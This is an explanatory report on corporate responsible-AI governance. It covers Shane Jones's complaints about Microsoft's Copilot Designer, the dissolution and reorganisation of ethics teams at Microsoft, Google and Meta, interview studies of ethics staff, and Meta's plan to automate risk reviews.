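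The January letter came days after sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Jones called the images an example of the abuse he had feared, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*. Microsoft answered that it had checked his techniques and found they did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*.

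That answer may have been correct, because Microsoft put its own filters on top of OpenAI's model. But it did not address Jones's main complaint in March, that Copilot Designer sometimes added harmful content to harmless requests. When he typed only "car accident", without bypassing any filter, one result showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images from innocent requests.

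Jones also found that the tool would draw realistic pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, although he acknowledged that it was fairly good at catching images of widespread gun violence and blood. According to SiliconANGLE, the broadcaster CNBC reproduced his results and found other prompts that produced possible copyright violations.

### What Jones asked for and what changed

Jones first asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When managers refused, he proposed adding warnings to the product and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". By his account, Microsoft had done neither by 6 March. He asked the FTC to help inform the public, particularly parents and teachers.

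His letter to the board committee contained three requests for independent inquiries. They were to examine:

1. whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his public letter
2. why management kept marketing AI products without telling consumers about known risks
3. whether Microsoft's system for reporting AI incidents was ready for a serious one

An independent inquiry would have given the committee a source of information other than the responsible-AI leaders who regularly reported to it.

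Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's testing, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). It added that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him. The FTC confirmed it had received his letter but declined to comment further.

Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures, because OpenAI had added different safeguards to its own product. If he was right, Microsoft could have removed many of the problems without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

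Within two days of the letters, Microsoft had blocked requests such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The tool also rejected requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that violent car crash scenes and copyright problems remained. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls.

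Jones had described the "pro choice" and assault-rifle examples in his internal post three weeks earlier. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the changes, although engineers may already have been working on them. The changes were also crude, because blocking "pro choice" prevents someone from making an ordinary campaign poster and does not reduce the model's tendency to add disturbing content to other pictures.

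Microsoft added these blocks quickly, and the Ethics and Society team had proposed a similar control for artists' names in the 2022 memo. A reliable list of living artists would have been longer and harder to maintain, but the basic method was available to Microsoft.

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people after users complained that it had drawn people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Jones cited this as an example for Microsoft to follow. But Google was under much heavier public pressure, so the comparison is not good evidence that its internal reviewers had more power than Microsoft's.

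Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Shane Jones*. The company has since added its own image model, MAI-Image-2, to Bing Image Creator. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that repeated testing of its models and the product had strengthened protection against images that break its rules.

### Channels for reporting concerns

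Jones's third request to the board concerned how Microsoft handled employees' warnings. The Office of Responsible AI had an email address for questions and concerns, and Jones said it forwarded messages to five employees. People who wrote to it received no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader of Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team.

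If that was the normal practice, the engineers who could fix a fault might never learn that a colleague had reported it. Jones contrasted this with cybersecurity, where Microsoft had an established system for reporting and responding to threats. He called the AI process "confusing, inconsistent, and immature", which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of its channels as robust.

People will still find faults in a product after it has passed a pre-release review. In 2025 Microsoft set out written procedures, involving staff from several departments, for 13 kinds of AI incident. The following year it reported that it had updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to cover AI concerns, and said it wanted employees to feel confident about raising them.

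The new incident procedures partly address Jones's complaint that Microsoft was unprepared. But when Microsoft announced the whistleblower changes, it did not mention his case or say whether employees would now get a tracking number and a deadline for a reply. It also did not explain when an employee may take a warning outside the company, the issue in his dispute with the legal department.

A whistleblower policy mainly protects the person who makes a report. Jones kept working at Microsoft, according to AIWI, but that gave him no say over whether Copilot Designer stayed on sale.

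## Why Microsoft and Google cut or moved their specialist ethics teams

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, and Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. Each company said it was reorganising the work to make it more effective, and most of the specialists moved to other jobs in the same company. But in a recorded meeting, a Microsoft vice-president gave his staff another reason: senior executives were pressing for OpenAI's models to be released quickly. Responsible-AI staff at many other companies have told researchers about similar conflicts between ethics work and launch dates.

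### Central teams and embedded staff

A company can keep its responsible-AI specialists in a central team or place them in the groups that build its products. The choice determines who sets the specialists' priorities and judges their work.

| | Central team | Embedded staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | The head of the specialist team | The managers of the product group |
| Who judges performance | Usually another specialist | A product manager, who also has launch dates and user numbers to meet |
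| Main advantages | Can compare many products and hold them to one standard | Learn about plans early and know the product well |
| Main drawbacks | May hear about a product late and need others to enforce their advice | Have little protection when they object, and may apply different standards in different groups |

Suppose a specialist embedded in a product team wants two more weeks to test a chatbot's medical answers. She can probably start testing at once because she works with the engineers every day, but the manager who would have to postpone the launch also writes her performance review. A central reviewer does not depend on that manager but may not see the chatbot until it is nearly finished.

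Microsoft's Ethics and Society team advised many product groups, as a central team does, but it belonged to the company's AI organisation, which mainly built products. It therefore lacked the separation from product executives that the Office of Responsible AI had under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

### The cuts to Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It showed product teams how to apply the principles from the Office of Responsible AI, and wrote rules where none existed. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, which helped designers imagine the harm a product might do and discuss it during development.

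By 2022 the team was studying the risks of adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's products, including the image generator covered in its memo on living artists. That October, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others.

John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high". They wanted to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation.

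One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, arguing that Microsoft's negative effects on society had been significant. He declined because "the pressures remain the same". He added that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that product teams would take on more of the work while the central hub gave up some of its responsibilities. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, he told the remaining staff on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

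The recording is good evidence of why Microsoft made the October cuts, because Montgomery was talking to colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent an explanation that made his superiors look impatient. It is weaker evidence about the March cuts, when Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people and managers had to find jobs to cut. The savings were trivial for a company that, according to Platformer, had invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

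Microsoft's leaders could also estimate what moving quickly might earn, while the Ethics and Society team could not put a comparable figure on the harm it hoped to prevent. When the company relaunched its Bing search engine with AI, it told investors that every percentage point of market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

Scott's position is awkward for Microsoft because he was one of the executives demanding speed and also led the Responsible AI Council with Smith. The two roles are not contradictory, since a chief technology officer has to care about both speed and safety, but an employee who thought Microsoft was moving too fast would have had to appeal to a council he helped lead.

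### The gap employees described and Crampton's defence

Employees told Platformer that the Ethics and Society team had made sure Microsoft's principles affected the design of its products. One said the closure left a basic gap in the design of AI products and exposed both the business and "human beings" to risk. The members who stayed after October had already struggled to carry out their plans with so few people.

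Natasha Crampton defended the decision in May 2023 in the post for Microsoft that also gave the company's staffing figures. She described three steps:

1. Microsoft invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use models such as GPT-4.
2. It moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams, to give those teams specialist expertise.
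3. It closed what was left of the Ethics and Society team, which affected seven people.

Crampton called the closure a hard decision, "guided by our experience of the most effective organizational structures".

Her argument has some force. A team of 30 could not attend every design meeting at a company of Microsoft's size, and specialists who join a design team can influence decisions that an outside adviser never hears about. The number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft also kept growing after the closure, so the company was not abandoning the subject.

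But she gave no evidence that the transferred specialists had more influence in their new jobs. She did not say how many there were, whether they still spent all their time on ethics, or who judged their work. The figure of seven is accurate for the last reduction but leaves out the larger one in October. She also did not mention the pressure for speed that Montgomery had described.

The timing also weakens her case. Microsoft had published a detailed Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, so product teams needed less help with ordinary AI systems than they had in 2020. But Microsoft didn't add requirements for generative AI until 2023. It broke up a team that wrote rules for new situations just as it began to sell a new kind of product.

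### The dispute over Google's Ethical AI group

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI group. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper warned about the energy large language models use, the prejudices in their training data, and the risk that people will mistake fluent text for understanding.

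Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not tell her. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work and that the authors had submitted it too late for a proper review.

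Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, the research manager who oversaw the group, resigned that April.

Unlike Microsoft, Google had not announced a plan to shrink its team. The dispute began over who could decide whether research appeared under Google's name. Dean's division also developed large language models, so Gebru and Mitchell were criticising technology their own superiors were responsible for. Dean may have been right that the paper had gaps, but his position made it hard to convince people that he was judging it only on its quality.

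*Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes an uproar over the two women's departures. Google responded by centralising its responsible-AI research under Marian Croak, who announced in May 2021 that the company would double its AI ethics research staff.

A year later Alex Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI group, said the promise had seemed more "marketing-oriented than actual reality", according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Croak replied that Google was still expanding its responsible-AI teams and increasing its overall investment. Google's figure of 200 experts for her centre does not show whether it kept the promise, because the centre was still growing towards that number.

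Hanna had left in February 2022 with Dylan Baker, an engineer from the same group, to join a research institute that Gebru had founded. A central team can lose several experts at once over one dispute with senior executives, because its members work closely together and share a manager.

### The split of Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team had roughly 30 people when the company split it up, according to BTW Media, a technology news site. About three stayed in the team, and the rest joined trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. Jen Gennai left her post suddenly, and Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist, moved to the software company Salesforce the same month.

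Google employed hundreds of other people who worked on AI oversight, and BTW Media found no reports of layoffs. But Responsible Innovation was the best-known of these teams, and its remit covered all of Google's main services. Google gave no details of how reviews would now work, so some employees were unsure whether the company would still apply its AI Principles properly.

Workload is one plausible reason Google moved the team into trust and safety. The team averaged about 17 reviews per member in 2023. Trust and safety was much larger and already monitored how people misused products after launch. Google said the change would help it expand the team's work.

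The move probably did little to change the reviewers' independence from product managers, because their former office, the Office of Compliance and Integrity, and trust and safety were both part of Google's global affairs division. It changed their purpose more. Trust and safety fights abuse, so its staff naturally ask how a fraudster or a bully might use a product, while an ethics reviewer may ask whether Google should build the product at all. Reviewers with many other duties may have less time for the second question.

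Responsible Innovation's authority had also been limited before the split. According to Digital Watch, most teams did not have to consult it about the AI Principles, although Gennai encouraged them to do so early. This helps to explain why Google could break up the team without rewriting its launch rules. If every release had needed the team's signature, Google would have had to announce who would sign instead.

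Google's motives are harder to judge than Microsoft's, because neither BTW Media nor Digital Watch quotes an internal discussion of the decision. Google split the team ten months after launching Bard, a launch that members of the team had opposed. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that executives wanted fewer objections, but Google's explanation, that the team had outgrown its structure, also fits the known facts.

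### Moves into and out of Google DeepMind

A few months later, in April 2024, Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He described the transfers to trust and safety as part of the same plan, which he said would clarify responsibility and improve communication between the people working on models, products and users.

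Pichai said the whole reorganisation would simplify decisions and "help us work better and faster". He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more testing by staff who try to make the models fail. Standard requirements can also help with speed, because a product team that knows them in advance wastes less time on late changes.

In the same note, he told employees that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He praised open discussion and did not link the remark to the responsible-AI teams. But staff whose job includes telling colleagues that a product may be unfair could reasonably wonder how much disagreement he would accept.

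In August 2026, Google told a team of about 90 people that it would move them from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared they would lose access to the work of the people developing Google's Gemini models and so fail to ask the right questions. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

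Google replied that many of its teams worked on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over its models and products. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. Nolan (2026) reported on DeepMind's troubles that month in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

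Google argued in 2024 that specialists work better near the people who build models, then argued in 2026 that they work better near other specialists. Each arrangement has a real advantage, and a company may learn from experience that it chose the wrong one. But Google did not explain what had gone wrong with the first, so its 2026 argument looks like a general justification for a reorganisation it wanted for other reasons.

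### What responsible-AI staff have told researchers

Interviews at other companies can show whether these cases are typical. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on responsible AI, but 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and interviewed 25. Most of the interviewees had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

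Both groups found many of their interviewees through recommendations from other interviewees, which can produce a sample of people with similar views. Some people Ali and colleagues approached refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The studies show in some detail how a problem arises, but with samples like these they cannot show how common it is across the industry.

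Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. Volunteers had trouble fitting ethics work into their performance reviews. Some staff put their work in terms executives would recognise by arguing that it was cheaper to fix a problem before launch than afterwards.

This approach has limits. A doctoral student who had interned at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. The company measured its success mainly by how much people used the platform, so without such proof it carried on as before.

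Ali and colleagues built on work by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019), who argued that the industry's faith in technical solutions, merit and the market conflicts with ethics work. Changing a bonus scheme would not remove objections that come from these beliefs. An engineer who holds them may oppose an ethics review even when nobody is pressing for a launch, because it seems to cast doubt on the judgement of talented people whose products are already popular.

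The staff in Ali and colleagues' study met little open hostility, and product teams often said they were happy to help, but product managers controlled the time and money. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if an ethical problem got in the way of a colleague's launch. A director outside the field said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because small teams could not audit every product, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

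*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), another interview study, found a similar division of labour, in which the people who assessed part of a system might have no power to act on the results. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Rakova and colleagues discussed possible remedies at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people worked through an imaginary company's problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising. They also did not have to work out what happens when an employee vetoes a useful product for a bad reason. Google Cloud's deal committee, which needed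 agreement from all four of its members, is a more practical version of the same idea.

Interviews by Ali and colleagues support part of Crampton's case for embedded staff. The interviewees said their advice worked best when a product was still an idea. When teams came to them after training a model, any large change threatened the launch date and caused resentment. A specialist who sits with the designers is more likely to hear about a product early.

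But the specialist still has to persuade a product manager to act. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This tactic is sensible when making a product more ethical also makes it better, but it fails when the honest advice is to drop the product.

Reorganising specialist teams disrupts their work even when everybody keeps a job. One intern had three different bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had already tried. Ethics staff without formal authority depend on people who trust them, and a reorganisation can separate them from those people. Google reorganised some part of its responsible-AI staff in 2021, 2022 and twice in 2024, then announced another move in 2026. Each change may have made sense alone, but together they gave specialists little time to build trust.

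### Personal risk

Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought that raising concerns could damage their careers. One man, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a serious fault near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect relatively junior staff to tell a team to cancel its product. Four of the 25 interviewees refused to be recorded.

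Some employees faced more risk than others. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups often felt a stronger duty to speak up, partly because they had experienced discrimination, and many mentioned what had happened to Gebru, who is Black. If these employees object more often and face worse consequences for it, a company can lose the people most likely to notice when its products treat a group unfairly.

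Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress in 2019, and some of their interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an interview study from June 2026, shows that the problem persists. One participant was tired of "bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines". KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the figures companies use to measure success. Women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone missing from the room.

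### What has changed since 2023

In the interviews from 2019 and 2022, many people in the field were still inventing their own jobs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published up to August 2025, and found that the work had become more professional since about 2023. More companies had specialist posts and regular procedures for testing fairness. Some staff now had documentation targets in their performance goals, which partly answers the complaint that nobody rewarded the work.

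For one of the reviewed studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They said the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers reported that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams were short of staff, and jobs were often insecure, especially user-facing and policy jobs. Staff frequently had to work within timetables and budgets set by the teams whose products they were checking, which sometimes left time only for superficial tests. Many did work beyond their formal roles, which contributed to burnout.

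Most of the 120 papers that mention the problem appeared in 2023 or later. Only 54 of the 161 papers are older, so even if all of those mentioned it, at least 66 of the 107 later papers, or about three in five, did too. Some papers from 2023 will have used interviews from a year or two earlier, so this figure describes the recent past better than the present.

Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft closed an ethics team during the period they studied. These five had little to gain from reporting that companies neglect this work, which makes the finding more credible. The review's main weakness is that only two of the studies it covers used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. The studies provide good evidence of what responsible-AI staff experience, but much less on whether a central team or embedded staff would make a given product safer.

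Deng and colleagues also looked at how staff win support from their leaders. Arguments about long-term profit and reputation can work, but several researchers warned that they encourage companies to treat ethics as branding. Legal requirements were more persuasive, especially in companies with established legal and compliance departments. This may be one reason Microsoft closed Ethics and Society but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which tracks new laws and turns them into company rules.

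## How Meta's Responsible AI team worked and why it was broken up

Meta's Responsible AI team made tools for measuring bias and documenting models, but most product teams were free to ignore them. Meta cut the team's staff in 2023, and that November it divided the remaining members between its generative AI and AI infrastructure groups. It had closed a separate advisory group, the Responsible Innovation team, fourteen months earlier. In 2025 reporters revealed that Meta planned to automate most of its product risk reviews, and that its written rules let chatbots flirt with children. The break-up explains little about either the plan or the rules.

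### Leaders, size and the five pillars

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's group belonged to Facebook's AI organisation, which also built the company's models. Its members had easy access to the engineers they advised, but both groups answered to the same vice-president, Jerome Pesenti. Rachad Alao, the group's engineering director, arrived in April 2019. Quiñonero Candela stepped down as lead in 2021 and later joined OpenAI. By 2022, Esteban Arcaute was the technical engineering lead.

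The team grew from 30 members in 2020 to nearly 40, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarises an Insider investigation. Google's Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft's Ethics and Society team were about the same size. A team of that size could not examine every model at a company that already had thousands in 2018, which helps explain why Meta's team concentrated on tools that engineers could use themselves.

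In June 2021 Facebook grouped its work under five "pillars", which it adapted largely from principles published by the OECD and by an expert group advising the European Commission:

- Privacy and security covered the reviews of how products collect and use personal data.
- Fairness and inclusion covered tests for bias and advice to product teams.
- Robustness and safety included a team that attacked Facebook's own content filters to find their weaknesses.
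- Transparency and control included tools that tell users why they see a particular post or advertisement.
- Accountability and governance covered appeals against decisions to remove content, and plans for an AI impact assessment.

The Responsible AI team led the work on fairness and helped with documentation, while other groups ran the privacy reviews and enforced the content rules. The pillars therefore described work done across the company and gave the team no authority over it.

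### Fairness Flow and model documentation

*Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (Kloumann and Tannen, 2021) described a Fairness team within Responsible AI that worked with product groups. Engineers could use the team's main tool, Fairness Flow, to compare a face-detection model's accuracy across ages, genders and skin tones, or a speech model's accuracy across accents.

Fairness Flow came with four definitions of fairness, because a model can satisfy one and fail another. For example, a speech model that gets 95% of words right in one accent and 88% in another would fail a test that requires equal accuracy but pass one that requires at least 85% in every accent. The team wrote guidance on which definition suited which situation. Facebook acknowledged that the tool could detect only certain forms of statistical bias in certain types of model.

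The team also helped develop model cards, short standard documents that describe what a model does and how well it works. Instagram's Equity team, a separate group, had made the most progress with them by mid-2021 and hoped to cover every Instagram model by the end of 2022. Responsible AI produced more than 20 "system cards" for the public, which explain how Facebook and Instagram recommend content. According to Benzinga, some insiders thought these had taken too long.

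Facebook pointed to its Portal video-calling device as a success. Staff had worked to make sure its camera, which follows people around a room, focused on them accurately regardless of skin tone or gender. The company also released more than 45,000 videos that outside researchers could use to run similar tests on their own systems.

### Whether product teams had to follow the advice

In March 2021 Hao reported that fairness testing was still largely optional. None of the teams working directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to do it, and nobody enforced the guidance on how to define fairness. Facebook still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth, so an engineer who spent a month correcting a model's bias might have had less to show at review time than a colleague who had increased clicks.

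Three months later, Facebook wrote that it was starting to add fairness to the goals of every product team in its AI organisation. It aimed "eventually" to require similar goals across the company, and it offered teams consultations with fairness experts. This went further than a voluntary tool, but a team with a fairness goal can still launch a product without meeting it.

Fairness could also reach a product through Facebook's Privacy Review, which used it as one of eight guiding expectations. Facebook had been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission since 2012, which made privacy reviews compulsory, according to current and former employees interviewed for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, an NPR investigation (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Risk assessors had to approve product updates before they went out to billions of users. The privacy staff therefore had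 the decision rights that Quiñonero Candela's lab had hoped for in 2018.

### The 2021 investigation

Hao's investigation for MIT Technology Review argued that Facebook's leaders had steered the team towards work on bias and away from misinformation and polarisation. The lab had little money in its first months because former employees struggled to win support for work that did not help Facebook grow. One early proposal would have hidden comments with extreme views unless a user chose to see them. Many of the lab's ideas remained theoretical.

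On 29 August 2018 President Trump promoted the claim that technology companies suppressed conservative opinions. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab began and asked how to remove bias from content-moderation models. Bias became the lab's top priority, and it got more money and staff. Alao told Hao that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding this work quickly.

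The evidence on what the team worked on is strong. Quiñonero Candela agreed that the team had not tried to change the ranking models to limit misinformation, and said this was other teams' job. Hao checked a list of Facebook's other projects on harmful content and found no team assigned to do this.

The evidence for Facebook's motive is weaker. The meeting came three weeks after Trump's accusation, which suggests that the accusation prompted it, but Facebook also had good reasons to care about bias because almost nobody had checked its models. The company denied that it was protecting growth or trying to get ahead of regulation.

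This priority had drawbacks even if the motive was good. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a firm advising companies on responsible AI, told Hao that the team's work seemed "oddly removed" from the questions Facebook faced about its effect on the world. A recommendation system can treat every group of users equally and still recommend extremist groups to all of them.

### Who could stop a model at Facebook

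Hao also described a dispute over what fairness meant. Joel Kaplan, then vice-president for global policy, ran a team that checked whether misinformation detectors affected conservatives more than liberals. According to a former researcher, his staff blocked the launch of those that did until engineers changed them.

The Responsible AI team's written guidance conflicted with the policy staff's test for fairness. Suppose users on one side of politics post 600 false items, users on the other side post 300, and a detector catches 80% of each. It flags 480 posts from the first side and 240 from the second. Under the guidance, the detector is fair because it treats false posts alike whoever writes them. It fails the policy staff's test because it flags more posts from one side, and engineers could make it pass only by letting through another 240 false posts from the first side or by flagging more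 posts from the second, including true ones.

The former researcher said that Kaplan's team once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for the team denied any pattern and said that reporters had mischaracterised individual cases. MIT Technology Review later corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used Fairness Flow. Many of the incidents happened before engineers adopted it, so they are not evidence that policy staff overruled the Responsible AI team's advice.

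If the researcher's account is right, some central staff at Facebook could stop a model. Those staff worked in public policy, and their duties included keeping good relations with politicians. The fairness specialists could write a definition but could not make the policy team use it.

### The Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice-president and designer, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a general practitioner, who looks at the whole patient and refers particular problems to specialists. Its members had backgrounds in subjects such as anthropology, civil rights and ethics.

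Product teams typically approached the Responsible Innovation team early in a design, and its advisers worked out which of ten areas of possible harm were relevant. These included safety, well-being, economic security and constructive discourse, so the advisers' scope was much wider than model fairness. They brought in specialists from elsewhere in the company and sometimes outsiders, who could include people the product might affect. In guidance written early in the pandemic, the team also asked designers of Covid-19 products to consider whether profiteers could exploit the products.

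Product teams consulted these advisers by choice, and separate privacy and safety reviewers examined products before launch. The advisers influenced some decisions. According to PC Gamer, they advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter potential partners by race.

Meta closed the team in September 2022. Taylor (2022), citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that most of its members, around two dozen people, would get other roles, but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. A spokesman told the Journal that most would keep doing similar work elsewhere in the company, according to CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*.

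Meta was trying to save money. In July it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Meta also said, according to IT World Canada, that it would do better to spend its resources for safe and ethical design on teams that each dealt with a particular issue.

In Stewart's analogy, Meta kept the specialists and let the general practitioner go. Privacy and child safety experts could still find problems in their own fields. But a product team with a new idea no longer had an obvious place to ask what might go wrong, and a harm that fell between two specialist teams was easier to miss.

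### From the 2022 merger to the break-up

In June 2022 Meta moved its central AI teams closer to its products, a change that *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* compares with earlier moves at Microsoft and Google. Pesenti left, Andrew Bosworth took charge of AI as chief technology officer, and the Responsible AI team moved out of the AI organisation and into the Social Impact team.

Under Arcaute, the work also shifted towards legal compliance. One insider described the new aim as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti told Insider that the change was reasonable but not everyone had welcomed it. Deng and colleagues found that company leaders respond well to legal requirements, which supports Pesenti's view. But a team that works from existing law has less reason to study harms that no law yet covers, such as a user's emotional attachment to a chatbot.

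Meta laid off some of the team in 2023, during what Zuckerberg called a drive for efficiency. By October it had an estimated 25 members, according to a second-hand count in Benzinga. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* also mentions layoffs earlier in the year.

On 18 November 2023 The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was splitting up what remained of the Responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI team, formed that February, and the others would move to AI infrastructure, which builds the systems for developing and running AI. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*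 reports that Meta said the same day that the members would keep working to prevent harm from AI.

Meta was putting more resources into generative AI, and Verdict reported that breaking up the team was part of that plan. No leaked recording explains the decision, as one does for Microsoft's. The team had also lost its original leader, its place in the organisation and about a third of its members. By the time Meta divided it in November, it was a small, compliance-minded group that had already lost most of its independence.

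### The case for moving the staff and the case against

Meta had a practical reason to put these specialists with the people building chatbots. A specialist who worked on the chatbots every day could catch more unwelcome replies than one in the Social Impact team. Meta was already releasing chatbots with the faces of celebrities. It had spent thousands of hours testing them, but Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said he could not guarantee that they would never say "something unwelcome", according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (2023).

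Meta's older models still ranked posts and chose advertisements for billions of people, and Fairness Flow existed mainly to test such models. Once most of the specialists had moved to generative AI, they probably paid less attention to the older models. Carvill said the specialists would continue to support responsible-AI work across Meta, but they now had to fit it around the needs of a product group.

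Critics of the break-up had a point in saying Meta had lost a team able to compare products across the company and warn about them. They could overstate the loss, though, because the team had never had the power to hold back a product.

To release products faster, Meta divided its AI staff again in May 2025, into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations for the underlying models, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Specialists who had spent eighteen months learning how the generative AI group worked had to adapt to another structure.

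### The plan to automate risk reviews

For years, people had carried out nearly all of Meta's reviews for privacy and "integrity," the company's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. In May 2025 Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them, and the team itself verifies before launch that it has done so. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. In most cases the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

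Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its AI products, but its experts then examine generative AI products before release. Meta's plan left more of the judgement to the people who wanted to launch the products.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true only if Meta can reliably identify the low-risk cases within those subjects. Meta relies on the questionnaire to do this, and a team filling it in may not recognise a risk it has never met before.

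Zvika Krieger, who directed the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told NPR that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", but accepted that some automation could help. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought that a company that wanted both speed and quality would need to use more AI and have people check it.

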